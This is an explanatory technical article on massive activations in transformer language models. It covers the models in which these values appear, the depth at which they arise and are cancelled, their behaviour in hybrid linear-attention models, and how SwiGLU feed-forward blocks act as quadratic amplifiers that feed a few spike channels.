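# Massive activations in transformer language models: how feed-forward blocks create them and why so few channels carry them

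## What are massive activations, and where in a transformer are they found?

Massive activations are extremely large values that appear at a few fixed places in the internal state of most transformer language models. The model keeps a vector of several thousand numbers for each piece of text it processes. Nearly all of these numbers are small, typically below 1 in magnitude, but on a few pieces of text, a few of them reach the hundreds or thousands. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named and catalogued these values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They also found that models can depend on them. Meta's Llama 2 7B broke down when they set four of the values to zero.

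Engineers often quantize models, which means storing their numbers in compact, low-precision formats. Massive activations make this harder because one enormous value stretches the range that the format has to cover. In Google's Gemma 3 models, some values exceed the limit of the common 16-bit format float16, about 65,500, and become infinities, as Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*.

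Each vector in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 coordinates, and massive activations appear in only two of them. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) proposed that so few are affected because one or two early feed-forward blocks amplify certain inputs quadratically, and only a few coordinates have weights that make the amplification strong.

### The parts of a transformer

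A tokenizer splits text into tokens (words, word fragments or punctuation marks), and a lookup table maps each token to a vector of d numbers. The model keeps one vector per token through all its layers and changes it only by adding to it. This vector is called the residual stream, and each of its d coordinates is a channel.

The additions come from blocks. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and each layer holds an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, 64 blocks in all. If the count starts at 1, odd numbers are attention blocks and even numbers are feed-forward blocks, so block 4 is the feed-forward block of the second layer. (Papers that count layers from zero call that layer 1.) Writing r for a token's residual stream and F for whatever the block computes, each block performs two steps:

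h = RMSNorm(r)

r ← r + F(h)

Engineers call this arrangement pre-norm because the normalization comes before the block. The normalization rescales only the block's input and leaves the residual stream unchanged, so a large value that one block adds stays in the stream until a later block adds its opposite.

RMSNorm, short for root mean square normalization, divides a vector by its typical size and then rescales each channel:

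h_k = γ_k · r_k / √( (1/d) Σ_j r_j² + ε )

Here γ_k is a learned scale for channel k, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Sun, Canziani and colleagues leave γ out of their formulas because a matrix multiplication follows every RMSNorm, and the matrix can absorb the scales without changing the result. The learned scales still matter for understanding how a trained model produces its large values. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced part of the amplification in Qwen3-4B, a model from Alibaba, to the RMSNorm just before the feed-forward block.

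The attention block moves information between tokens through several heads that work in parallel. In each head, three learned matrices turn a token's h into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, gives a score. The softmax function converts a token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head's output for that token is the weighted average of the values. A mask removes later tokens from the calculation, so the first token can attend only to itself. A final matrix maps the combined output of the heads back to d channels.

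The feed-forward block works on each token separately. Most recent models use the SwiGLU design, which has three matrices:

F(h) = W_down · ( SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h) )

The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry, and SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x)), a smooth function close to x when x is large and positive and close to 0 when x is large and negative. W_gate and W_up each map the d channels to a larger number m of intermediate units, often three or four times as many. In Llama 3.2 1B, for instance, d is 2,048 and m is 8,192. W_down maps them back. Let g_i and u_i be the rows of W_gate and W_up that belong to unit i, and D_ki the entry of W_down that connects unit i to channel k. The amount that the block adds to channel k is then

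F(h)_k = Σ_i D_ki · SiLU(g_i · h) · (u_i · h)

Every unit thus multiplies two signals that both come from the same input, and the down-projection decides which channels receive the product.

### Definition and sizes

Sun, Chen and colleagues count a value as a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same hidden state, or more. They use "hidden state" to mean the residual stream of all tokens at the end of a layer. They call the definition loose, and its two thresholds are rules of thumb that picked out the right values in the models they examined.

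Sun, Chen and colleagues fed short sentences to Llama 2 7B, which produced hidden states of about 40,000 values each, and found at most four massive activations in any hidden state. All were in channels 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or newline. The table gives the largest magnitudes they recorded for this model and two others.

| Model | Five largest magnitudes | Median | Channels |
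|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622; 1,547; 802; 477; 157 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,264; 781; 51; 51; 47 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,100; 5,296; 1,015; 468; 303 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 |

Values drop steeply after the massive ones. In Llama 2 7B, the tenth-largest value is about 46 and the hundredth about 11, and a value of only 1.1 ranks in the top 1 percent. The definition's second condition excludes the fifth-largest value, 157, which passes the first threshold but is only about 800 times the median.

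The values also vary little from text to text. Over 100 sequences, the largest activation in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and the second largest averaged −1,507 with a standard deviation of 83. Two entries of that size alone bring the vector's root mean square to about 46, so RMSNorm shrinks an ordinary value of 0.2 to about 0.004 before applying its learned scales.

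Fixed thresholds work less well for small models. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, studied Pythia, a suite of nine models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI released together with checkpoints from their training. In the smallest Pythia model, the top values in the third layer stand far above everything else and show the familiar spike. Yet they stay below 100, and the largest is only 83 times the median. The thresholds would count this model as having no massive activations at all. The authors therefore dropped the cut-off and tracked the ratio itself:

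ratio = max |r| / median |r|

The ratio of the maximum activation to the median across all tokens and channels at the end of a layer, averaged over ten text sequences, reaches 2,350 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3,200 in the 12-billion-parameter one. None of these models has such a spike before training.

The formula for RMSNorm gives another reason to use a ratio. If every vector in the residual stream were ten times as large, each block would receive almost the same input, because the normalization divides the factor out. An absolute limit of 100 therefore depends on a scale that has almost no effect on the rest of the computation. Absolute sizes also don't follow the parameter count closely. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) records a value of 17,536 on the first token of a model with the 410-million-parameter Pythia design, similar to the values above 15,000 that Sun,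 Chen and colleagues saw in Llama 2 70B.

Every model has such a ratio, so computing it does not settle whether a model "has" massive activations. Papers also compute it differently. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) averages each channel's magnitude over all tokens, then divides the largest of these averages by their median. This gives ratios of 34 and 28 for its standard models with 160 and 290 million parameters. Averaging dilutes a spike that occurs on only one token, so these figures are not comparable with the Pythia ratios.

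### Five regularities

Sun, Canziani and colleagues call the affected channels spike channels and the affected tokens spike tokens. They list five properties that recur across models and prompts, and any explanation of massive activations has to account for all five.

1. They appear only in intermediate layers. In Llama 2 7B they arise in the second layer, stay almost constant up to layer 30 of 32 and then fade.
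2. They appear in very few channels, and the channels are the same for every input.
3. The spike channels rise together. A text with a full stop or newline gives Llama 2 7B four massive activations, two on each spike token. A text with neither gives two, both on the first token.
4. The ratios between the spike channels hardly change. The averages above, 2,557 and 1,507, stand in a ratio of 1.70.
5. They appear on very few tokens.

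The table of magnitudes provides a small check on the fourth property. For Llama 2 7B, the ratio between the two largest values is 1.69, and the ratio between the next two is 1.68. These nearly equal ratios suggest that each pair belongs to one of the two spike tokens. If so, the second token's spike is less than a third as tall as the first's but has the same proportions, which means that a spike's height depends on the token, while its proportions are set by something else that all tokens share.

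Sun, Canziani and colleagues drew these usual patterns mainly from the Llama and Qwen families. Owen and colleagues tested a wider range of models and found exceptions to some of the patterns. In Gemma 2 2B and several Gemma 3 models, the values keep growing from layer to layer, whereas in Llama 2 7B they plateau. In Falcon 7B and two Gemma 3 models, ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold" carry massive activations. The second property held in every model where Owen and colleagues found massive activations, with the activations confined to very few, fixed channels. The concentration in a few channels is thus better supported across architectures than the pattern over depth or the choice of tokens.

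### Three things that massive activations are not

Dettmers and colleagues had already described large values in language models in 2022, in research on quantization. They reported outlier features, which are channels whose values are large on many tokens. A massive activation is a single number, at one channel and one token, whereas an outlier feature is a whole channel. The two also differ in size. Under the definition that Sun, Chen and colleagues took from the 2022 work, a channel is an outlier feature if its magnitude exceeds 6 in more than a quarter of the layers and on more than 6 percent of tokens, in over 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 such channels in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, none of which was a spike channel.

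The same channel can carry massive activations and be an outlier feature. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports massive activations above 1,000 on the first token in Qwen3-235B-A22B, in channels 1806 and 1423. Channel 1423 is also large on most other tokens, which makes it an outlier feature as well. Outlier features can also occur without massive activations. In Qwen3-Next, the largest value is only 38.5 and no massive activation stands out, but channel 1572 is consistently larger than all others across tokens.

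The distinction also affects how to interpret results on small models. Vemula reports that in the standard 290-million-parameter model, the dominant channel's magnitude on the first token is 1.01 times its magnitude over all tokens. A channel that is barely larger on the first token than elsewhere looks more like an outlier feature than like the spikes in Llama 2 7B, although the paper calls it a massive activation.

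The definition of massive activations covers only values in the residual stream, after a feed-forward block's output has been added to it, so large values inside the block don't count. Mixture-of-experts models illustrate the difference. They replace each feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and run only a few of them for each token. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, measured the largest output of the down-projection for every expert in several such models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, three experts out of 6,144 stand out, with maximum outputs of 744, 540 and 430, while the fourth-highest expert reaches 63.5. The three are in successive early layers, and their outputs add up in the residual stream to form the massive activations. When Su and colleagues removed all three experts, the massive activations disappeared.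 Some experts in the final layers also produce extreme outputs, but these play no part in forming massive activations, so a large block output can cause a massive activation only if it occurs at the right depth.

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention regardless of its content. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses a common measure of sinks, the fraction of heads whose average attention weight on the token is at least 0.3. Sinks and massive activations often occur on the same token, and massive activations can help cause sinks, but the two are separable. In tests on Qwen3 in *Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026), a sink formed at layer 3 for 10 of 50 prompts and at layer 7 for the other 40. The jump to an extreme activation came at layer 6 in both groups, so it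 cannot have caused the earlier sinks. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) describes a model that was trained with a modified attention mask and has a stronger sink than its baseline but much smaller hidden-state norms.

### Which models have them

The 2024 survey by Sun, Chen and colleagues covered 25 models from eight families: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Phi, MPT, Falcon, OPT and GPT-2. It showed that massive activations were widespread among the open models of the time, and it grouped many of the models by which tokens have them. In Llama 2 13B, MPT and GPT-2, only the first token does. In Llama 2 7B and its chat version, the first full stop or newline does too. A larger group, including Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Falcon 40B and Phi-2, also has massive activations at other punctuation and at words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of".

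Training a model further to follow instructions left the positions and values of its massive activations largely unchanged, except in Mixtral, which lost its spikes on newlines. Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B share spike channel 2070, from which the researchers inferred that Mixtral may have started from Mistral 7B's weights.

By default, Sun, Chen and colleagues ran the models in that survey without the special beginning-of-sequence token that many tokenizers place before the text, so they could have missed massive activations that appear only with it. Owen and colleagues ran each model with and without the token, and found that Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B showed massive activations only when it was present.

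Later studies have added newer and larger models to the list. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families, and found massive activations of around 400 in Llama 3.2 1B. The table lists the main additions since 2024.

| Models | Massive activations? | Source |
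|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Phi-4, OLMo 7B (July 2024 version) | Yes | Owen and colleagues |
| Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Only with the beginning-of-sequence token | Owen and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 7B | None found | Owen and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, Qwen3 8B and 14B | Yes | Sun, Canziani and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Yes | Su and colleagues |
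| Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | Qiu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-Next | None prominent | Qiu and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS | None on tokens of the text | Qiu and colleagues |

Two of the models without massive activations, Qwen3-Next and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, use altered attention. Qwen3-Next multiplies the attention output by a learned gate, and GPT-OSS gives each attention head a learned sink that is not part of the text. Qiu and colleagues think that these additions do what other models need massive activations to do. OLMo 2 7B also lacks massive activations.

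Massive activations also occur in image models. Sun, Chen and colleagues found them in CLIP and DINOv2 but not in MAE, and *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports them in small vision transformers as well as in the language model Pythia 160M. All of these findings concern models with public weights, because measuring massive activations requires access to the residual stream.

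## At which depth do massive activations appear and disappear?

In Llama 2 7B, the largest value on a spike token jumps from an ordinary size to more than 2,000 in a single block. It stays near that level for over fifty blocks, then drops sharply just before the end of the network. Sun, Canziani and colleagues recorded the three largest channel magnitudes after every block and found the same pattern in other Llama and Qwen models. They call a block that adds massive activations a step-up block, and one that cancels them a step-down block.

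In 2024, Sun, Chen and colleagues measured activations at the end of each layer and found that massive activations reach almost their full size within a single layer, the second in Llama 2 7B and the fourth in Llama 2 13B. They concluded that massive activations don't build up gradually over many layers. The layer where this jump happens doesn't seem to depend on the text. Shi and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B inputs from several kinds of task, ranging from about 10 tokens to more than 1,000, and the jump always happened in the same layer.

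### Why an injected value persists

Because blocks only ever add to the residual stream, its value in channel k after block i is the token's initial embedding e_k plus all the block outputs so far:

r_k = e_k + F_1(h_1)_k + F_2(h_2)_k + … + F_i(h_i)_k

Here h_j is the normalized input to block j. If block 4 adds 2,500 to channel k, the total stays high until later blocks add about −2,500.

The blocks in the middle of the network add little to the spike channels. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that their contributions are typically two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the massive activations, or roughly 2.5 to 25 for a value of 2,500. Llama 2 7B has 57 blocks between its step-up and step-down blocks. If all 57 contributions had the same sign, they would add about 140 at the lower end of that range and more than 1,400 at the upper end. The value therefore stays nearly flat only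 if most contributions are near the lower end or they largely cancel out. In the Gemma models whose values keep rising with depth, the contributions may consistently have the same sign.

Experiments on small networks support this explanation of the plateau. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, networks without residual connections still developed massive activations in early layers, but the values largely did not propagate to later layers. Residual connections are therefore needed for the plateau but not for the initial jump.

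### Which blocks add and remove the values

Each layer contains both an attention block and a feed-forward block, so measurements at the end of a layer cannot separate their effects. Sun, Canziani and colleagues therefore plotted the residual stream after every block, to show when the value rises, and the output of each block alone, to show which block caused the rise. One or two early blocks have outputs as extreme as the values that then appear in the stream, so the values do not build up slowly.

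The table gives the blocks they identified in six models.

| Model | Number of blocks | Step-up | Step-down, feed-forward | Step-down, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 | none |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94 | 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 | none |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | none | 79 |

Every step-up block in the table is a feed-forward block in the first fifth of the network. Step-down blocks vary more. In Llama 3 8B, the cancellation happens in the last block, 64 of 64. In four of the six models, an attention block does at least part of the cancellation, and in Qwen3 14B it does all of it. Amplification in feed-forward blocks can therefore explain how massive activations appear in all six models, but it can't fully explain how they disappear in those four.

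An attention block can cancel a spike more simply. The first token attends only to itself, so the block applies a fixed linear map to that token's normalized input. Once a spike dominates this input, the input is nearly the same for every text, and so is the map's output. Training only has to make that output the opposite of the spike. In Llama 2 13B, the normalized input has a length of about 72 (the square root of 5,120, the number of channels, ignoring learned scales), and the spike has a length of about 1,500. The map would have to enlarge its input about 21 times to cancel the spike by itself, but in this model a feed-forward block does part of the cancelling.

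Spikes are harder to cancel when their heights differ between tokens. In Llama 2 7B, the spike on the full stop or newline appears to be less than a third as tall as the one on the first token, but after RMSNorm both tokens have values of roughly 55 and 33 in the two spike channels. Block 62 has to subtract about three times as much from the first token, even though these channels of its input are nearly the same for both tokens. Information about the height has to come mainly from the other channels, which normalization shrinks less on the token with the smaller spike.

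Models may learn this cancellation because they also apply RMSNorm before the final prediction. A remaining spike would make the normalized input to that prediction nearly identical for all spike tokens. The model would then predict almost the same next word after any first token, which training penalizes.

Shi and colleagues observed that massive activations reappear on the first token in the last two layers, but did not explain why. In Qwen3 8B, the step-down blocks are the feed-forward blocks of those two layers. The late activity may therefore be these blocks cancelling the original spike, which requires equally large outputs.

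### Comparing layer numbers across papers

Most papers number layers instead of blocks. If layers are numbered from 1, layer n contains attention block 2n − 1 and feed-forward block 2n. Shi and colleagues trace the jump to the feed-forward block of a layer they call the Massive Emergence Layer. They place it at layer 7 in Qwen3 8B and layer 4 in Qwen2.5 7B. The corresponding blocks, 14 and 8, match the table above, although Qwen2.5 7B has a second step-up block at 10. The next table converts layer numbers to block numbers for other models, assuming that the feed-forward block is the source in each.

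| Model | Layer | Block | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 4 | Sun, Chen and colleagues; Shi and colleagues |
| Phi-3-mini | 2 | 4 | Shi and colleagues |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B Chat | 2 | 4 | Shi and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 5 | 10 | Shi and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 12 | Shi and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 7 | 14 | Shi and colleagues |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 7 | 14 | Shi and colleagues |
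| Llama 2 70B | 9 | 18 | Sun, Chen and colleagues |

In the two Llama 3.1 entries, the jump occurs one layer later in the instruction-tuned model than in the base model. This is odd, because instruction tuning left the layer unchanged in Qwen2.5 7B.

Counting layers from zero can also make results look inconsistent. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama 2 the norm of the first token and the attention it receives both rise sharply around layer 2. The norm is measured at each layer's input, and the output of block 4 first reaches the input of the third layer, which is layer 2 if the paper counts from zero. If it does, the result matches the finding by Sun, Chen and colleagues that attention in Llama 2 7B concentrates on the spike tokens from the third layer onward.

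Shi and colleagues also removed the emergence layer's feed-forward block to test how much the massive activations depend on it. Large values still appeared on the same token in the middle layers but faded in deeper ones, so other blocks can evidently produce them when the usual source is missing. When only the RMSNorm before the feed-forward block was removed, the massive activations remained but were much smaller.

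### Models that mix linear and full attention

The six models in the first table use full attention in every layer. Full attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention needs less computation because it compresses the earlier tokens into a running state of fixed size, but this makes exact recall harder. Hybrid models such as Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear therefore combine many linear-attention layers with fewer full-attention layers.

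Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found a different pattern over depth in these hybrids. They followed the token that receives the most attention and recorded its largest value in each layer. The value peaks just before each full-attention layer and falls afterwards. They call these peaks pre-attention spikes.

The first experiment covered five linear-attention designs at two sizes, 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each model had 24 layers, two of them with full attention. Across 500 texts, the largest value in a run of linear layers came in the run's last layer at least 99.4 percent of the time in every model. Choosing randomly among the 11 layers in a run would be right 9 percent of the time. Location alone is weak evidence, because ordinary tokens often peak there too, 93 percent of the time in the larger HGRN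 model. The height of the peak distinguishes the most-attended token from ordinary tokens much better. In that model, the peak is typically about 20 times the largest earlier value in the run for the most-attended token, compared with 1.4 times for ordinary tokens.

Su, Sun and colleagues tested whether full attention determines where massive activations appear. They trained three 340-million-parameter models from scratch, each with 24 layers and a single full-attention layer at position 4, 12 or 20. The massive activations always formed in the layer just before the full-attention layer. They were weak when full attention was at position 4, pronounced when it was at 12 and largest when it was at 20.

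With more full-attention layers, the values between spikes get closer to the height of the spikes. One measure of this is the ratio of the values between two spikes to the height of the lower spike, capped at 100 percent. For the five designs at 1.3 billion parameters, the average ratio was 7 to 27 percent with two full-attention layers, 27 to 60 percent with four, and 78 to 93 percent with eight. With eight, the curve begins to resemble the long plateau of a standard transformer.

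Su, Sun and colleagues explain both shapes by when the cancellation happens. In one 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid, they followed a single channel on a single token. Layer 11 added a large value, the token drew a disproportionate share of attention in layer 12, and an opposite update in layer 12 removed most of the value. By their explanation, a plateau would form if the cancellation came later. Their evidence for plateaus is less direct, because many of their plots pick the largest channel separately at each layer, so an apparent plateau could be made up of different channels. In a separate check on two hybrids with eight full-attention layers, the largest channel stayed the same from one layer to the next 74 percent of the time in the smaller model and 87 percent in the larger, so the plateaus do mostly consist of the same few channels.

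The pattern also appears in 12 public hybrid models with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters, but less cleanly. In 11 of them, the peak falls just before a full-attention layer more than 90 percent of the time. In Nvidia's Nemotron-H-8B, the figure is exactly 75 percent, probably because one of its four full-attention layers never has a peak before it. Some peaks are also small. In Nemotron-H-47B, the typical peak is only about 20 percent higher than the largest earlier value.

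Sizes vary between models even more than shapes do. The average height between spikes is 245 to 413 in the three Nemotron-H models but only 14 to 24 in the four Qwen3.5 models, far below the usual threshold of 100 for a massive activation. The full-attention layers in Qwen3.5 multiply their output by a learned gate. When Su, Sun and colleagues added such gates to their own hybrids, the spikes and plateaus became much smaller but stayed in the same places. Limiting the signals inside the feed-forward blocks had less effect, lowering the peak on the first token from 261 to 241.

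Interventions on six hybrid models confirmed that the full-attention layers depend on these spikes. Setting the first token's four largest values to zero at the input of each full-attention layer cut average accuracy on ten tasks from 51.6 to 29.4 percent. Keeping the values high between full-attention layers raised accuracy on four retrieval tasks from 35.3 to 37.1 percent, which suggests these models cancel their spikes earlier than is best for retrieval.

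The claim that massive activations have one early source fits the standard transformers in the table, although Qwen2.5 7B has two step-up blocks. But hybrids can create massive activations several times, and as late as layer 19 of 24.

The placement of full attention doesn't explain the timing in standard transformers either. Qwen3 8B has full attention from its first layer, yet its massive activations appear only in the seventh. Sun, Chen and colleagues suggested that a model needs its first few layers to process a token's meaning and pass it to other positions before it can reuse that token. The weak spike in the hybrid with full attention at layer 4 is consistent with a need for some depth, but it doesn't test this explanation. The hybrids also make it harder to explain why so few channels carry the spikes. If feed-forward blocks create the spikes in hybrids too, several blocks at different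 depths must strongly amplify their input into mostly the same few channels.

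## How can a feed-forward block act as a quadratic amplifier?

Each intermediate unit of a SwiGLU block multiplies two signals from the same input, so doubling both signals makes their product four times as large. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call the step-up blocks "directional quadratic amplifiers" because the output grows with the square of the input's alignment with one direction. The linear algebra behind this also explains why the spike channels rise together and in fixed proportions.

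### From two signals to a quadratic form

The starting point is the formula for what a feed-forward block adds to channel k:

F(h)_k = Σ_i D_ki · SiLU(g_i · h) · (u_i · h)

SiLU barely changes large positive numbers: SiLU(3) is 2.86 and SiLU(5) is 4.97. On spike tokens in Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that SiLU changes the gate signals little, so they replaced SiLU(x) with x, although this is a poor approximation in some other models. The formula then becomes

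F(h)_k ≈ Σ_i D_ki · (g_i · h) · (u_i · h)

The product of the two dot products equals hᵀ(g_i u_iᵀ)h. Here g_i u_iᵀ is the outer product of the two rows, a d × d matrix whose entry in row p and column q is the p-th entry of g_i times the q-th entry of u_i. Adding up the units gives

F(h)_k ≈ hᵀ U_k h, with U_k = Σ_i D_ki · g_i u_iᵀ

A function of this kind is a quadratic form. The entry of U_k in row p and column q determines how much the product h_p · h_q contributes to channel k.

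Each feed-forward block in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 of these matrices, one per channel. Each matrix is a weighted sum of the same 11,008 outer products, one per intermediate unit, and only the down weights D_ki differ between channels. Any difference in gain between two channels of the same block therefore comes from the down-projection.

In this section, W_gate and W_up include the learned RMSNorm scales (column j of each matrix is multiplied by γ_j), so h is the normalized vector before scaling.

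### Eigenvalues and eigenvectors

Part of U_k has no effect on the output. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part A, where Aᵀ = −A. A single number equals its own transpose, so hᵀAh = hᵀAᵀh = −hᵀAh, and only zero equals its own negative. The output therefore depends only on the symmetric part:

S_k = ½ (U_k + U_kᵀ)

A symmetric matrix has d real eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_d, and one can choose eigenvectors v_1, …, v_d that have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. In terms of these, the quadratic form is a sum of squares:

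hᵀ S_k h = Σ_j λ_j · (v_j · h)²

Each term squares the input's component along one eigenvector and multiplies the result by the corresponding eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue raises the channel's value and a negative one lowers it. Reversing an eigenvector doesn't change the term, because the component is squared.

A quadratic form with two inputs shows why the eigenvalues have to come from the symmetric part, S_k. Suppose the output is h_1 · h_2. The matrix U then has a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere, so both its eigenvalues are 0, although the output usually isn't. The symmetric part has ½ in both off-diagonal entries, and its eigenvalues are ½ and −½. Weighting the squared projections onto its unit eigenvectors by these eigenvalues gives ¼(h_1 + h_2)² − ¼(h_1 − h_2)², which equals h_1 · h_2.

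Among inputs of equal length, the one along the eigenvector of S_k whose eigenvalue has the largest absolute value produces the output with the largest magnitude. That absolute value is a natural measure of a channel's gain, or how strongly its quadratic form amplifies an input. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also use the Frobenius norm of U_k, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This norm is never smaller than the largest absolute eigenvalue of S_k, so high gain requires a large norm. A large norm does not guarantee high gain, because the norm also includes the antisymmetric part of U_k, which does not affect the quadratic form. For example, if two units have each other's gate and up rows swapped and have opposite down weights, U_k can have a large norm while its quadratic form is zero.

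### An earlier use of the method

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, had already analysed feed-forward layers in this way. They studied bilinear layers, which are like SwiGLU blocks without the SiLU function, so the quadratic form is exact for every input. Using only the weights, they build the symmetric matrix for a chosen output direction and compute its eigenvectors. S_k is the special case in which the output direction is a single channel.

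In networks that recognize handwritten digits, Pearce and colleagues found that only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large enough to matter. Keeping just a handful of eigenvectors per digit barely reduced accuracy. In one of their tests, a network learned to answer "true" if an image resembled either a hidden target image or its photographic negative. The matrix for this answer had a single dominant eigenvalue, which was positive, and its eigenvector alone was enough to do the task. Squaring an image's projection onto that eigenvector gives a high output for both the target and its negative. This quadratic form is much like the one that Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe for spike channels.

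*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, notes that the method works only for bilinear layers and suggests fine-tuning SiLU models into bilinear ones before analysing them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues instead left the models unchanged and applied the quadratic form only to tokens on which SiLU(x) is close to x. Their matrices therefore describe what a step-up block does to spike tokens, but may describe its effect on ordinary text poorly.

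### The eigenvalues of a single unit

Suppose one unit dominates channel k, with down weight a, gate row g, up row u and an angle θ between the two rows. Then

S_k = (a/2) · (g uᵀ + u gᵀ)

This matrix sends every vector into the plane that contains g and u, so at most two of its eigenvalues differ from zero. To find them, let ĝ and û be the rows scaled to length 1, so that ĝ · û = cos θ. Multiplying out gives

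(ĝ ûᵀ + û ĝᵀ)(ĝ + û) = (cos θ + 1)(ĝ + û)

(ĝ ûᵀ + û ĝᵀ)(ĝ − û) = (cos θ − 1)(ĝ − û)

The eigenvectors therefore point along ĝ + û, halfway between the rows, and along ĝ − û, at a right angle to that. Restoring the lengths and the down weight gives the eigenvalues:

λ₊ = a‖g‖‖u‖ · (cos θ + 1)/2

λ₋ = a‖g‖‖u‖ · (cos θ − 1)/2

If the rows are perpendicular, the two eigenvalues have the same size and opposite signs, so some inputs raise the channel as strongly as others lower it. At cos θ = 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and −0.05 times a‖g‖‖u‖, and one direction already dominates. If the rows point the same way, λ₋ is zero and the form reduces to a single square:

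F(h)_k ≈ λ · (s · h)², with λ = a‖g‖‖u‖

Here s is the common direction of the two rows. If the rows point in opposite directions, the result is still a single square, but the sign of λ is reversed. A matrix with only one nonzero eigenvalue is called rank-one.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found nearly collinear rows of this kind in Llama 2 7B, in units with unusually large down weights into the spike channels. Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling FP8 Training to Trillion-Token LLMs*, had earlier linked aligned gate and up rows to extreme values inside SwiGLU blocks. They pointed out that common activation functions such as ReLU and GELU grow at most linearly with a large input, whereas the output of a SwiGLU unit with aligned rows grows quadratically. *PowLU* (2026), which proposes a replacement for SwiGLU, also attributes outliers during training to this quadratic growth.

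However, alignment alone cannot produce a very high gain. Turning two perpendicular rows until they are collinear only doubles the largest eigenvalue, from a‖g‖‖u‖/2 to a‖g‖‖u‖. Any further increase must come from longer rows, a larger down weight or several units that reinforce each other. Alignment mainly removes the eigenvalue of opposite sign, so that the channel depends on a single direction.

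### Why the direction of the input decides the output

RMSNorm gives every input the same length, √d, if one ignores the tiny constant ε. The dot product s · h therefore equals √d times the cosine of the angle between s and h, and squaring it gives

F(h)_k ≈ λ · d · cos²(s, h)

Only the direction of the residual stream counts, not its length, and doubling the cosine quadruples the output.

This is easy to check in a model with only four channels. Let one unit have g = u = (3, 0, 0, 0) and a down weight of 5. Then λ = 5 · 3 · 3 = 45 and s = (1, 0, 0, 0). The inputs (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have length 2, the square root of the number of channels, so RMSNorm can output either.

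- For (2, 0, 0, 0), both signals are 6, and the output is 5 · 6 · 6 = 180. The cosine is 1, and the formula also gives 45 · 4 · 1 = 180.
- For (1, 1, 1, 1), both signals are 3, and the output is 5 · 3 · 3 = 45. The cosine is ½, and the formula gives 45 · 4 · ¼ = 45.

With the actual SiLU function, the outputs are 179.6 and 42.9, so the approximation is good for both inputs. But it fails for (−2, 0, 0, 0). The quadratic form gives 180 again, because negating the input doesn't change its value. SiLU, however, reduces a gate signal of −6 to about −0.015, so the actual output is only 0.4.

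The exact outputs for (2, 0, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0, 0) add up to 180. Something similar is true of every SwiGLU block, because the factors by which SiLU multiplies x and −x always add up to 1:

F(h)_k + F(−h)_k = hᵀ U_k h

This identity is exact, and it shows that the quadratic form is accurate for an input h if the block's output for −h is small compared with its output for h. In a related result, Mao and colleagues proved that when one input channel is very large, the output grows with the square of that channel's value, and only units with a positive gate signal contribute to this growth. A SwiGLU amplifier therefore responds to one side of the spike direction, unlike a bilinear layer, which responds to both.

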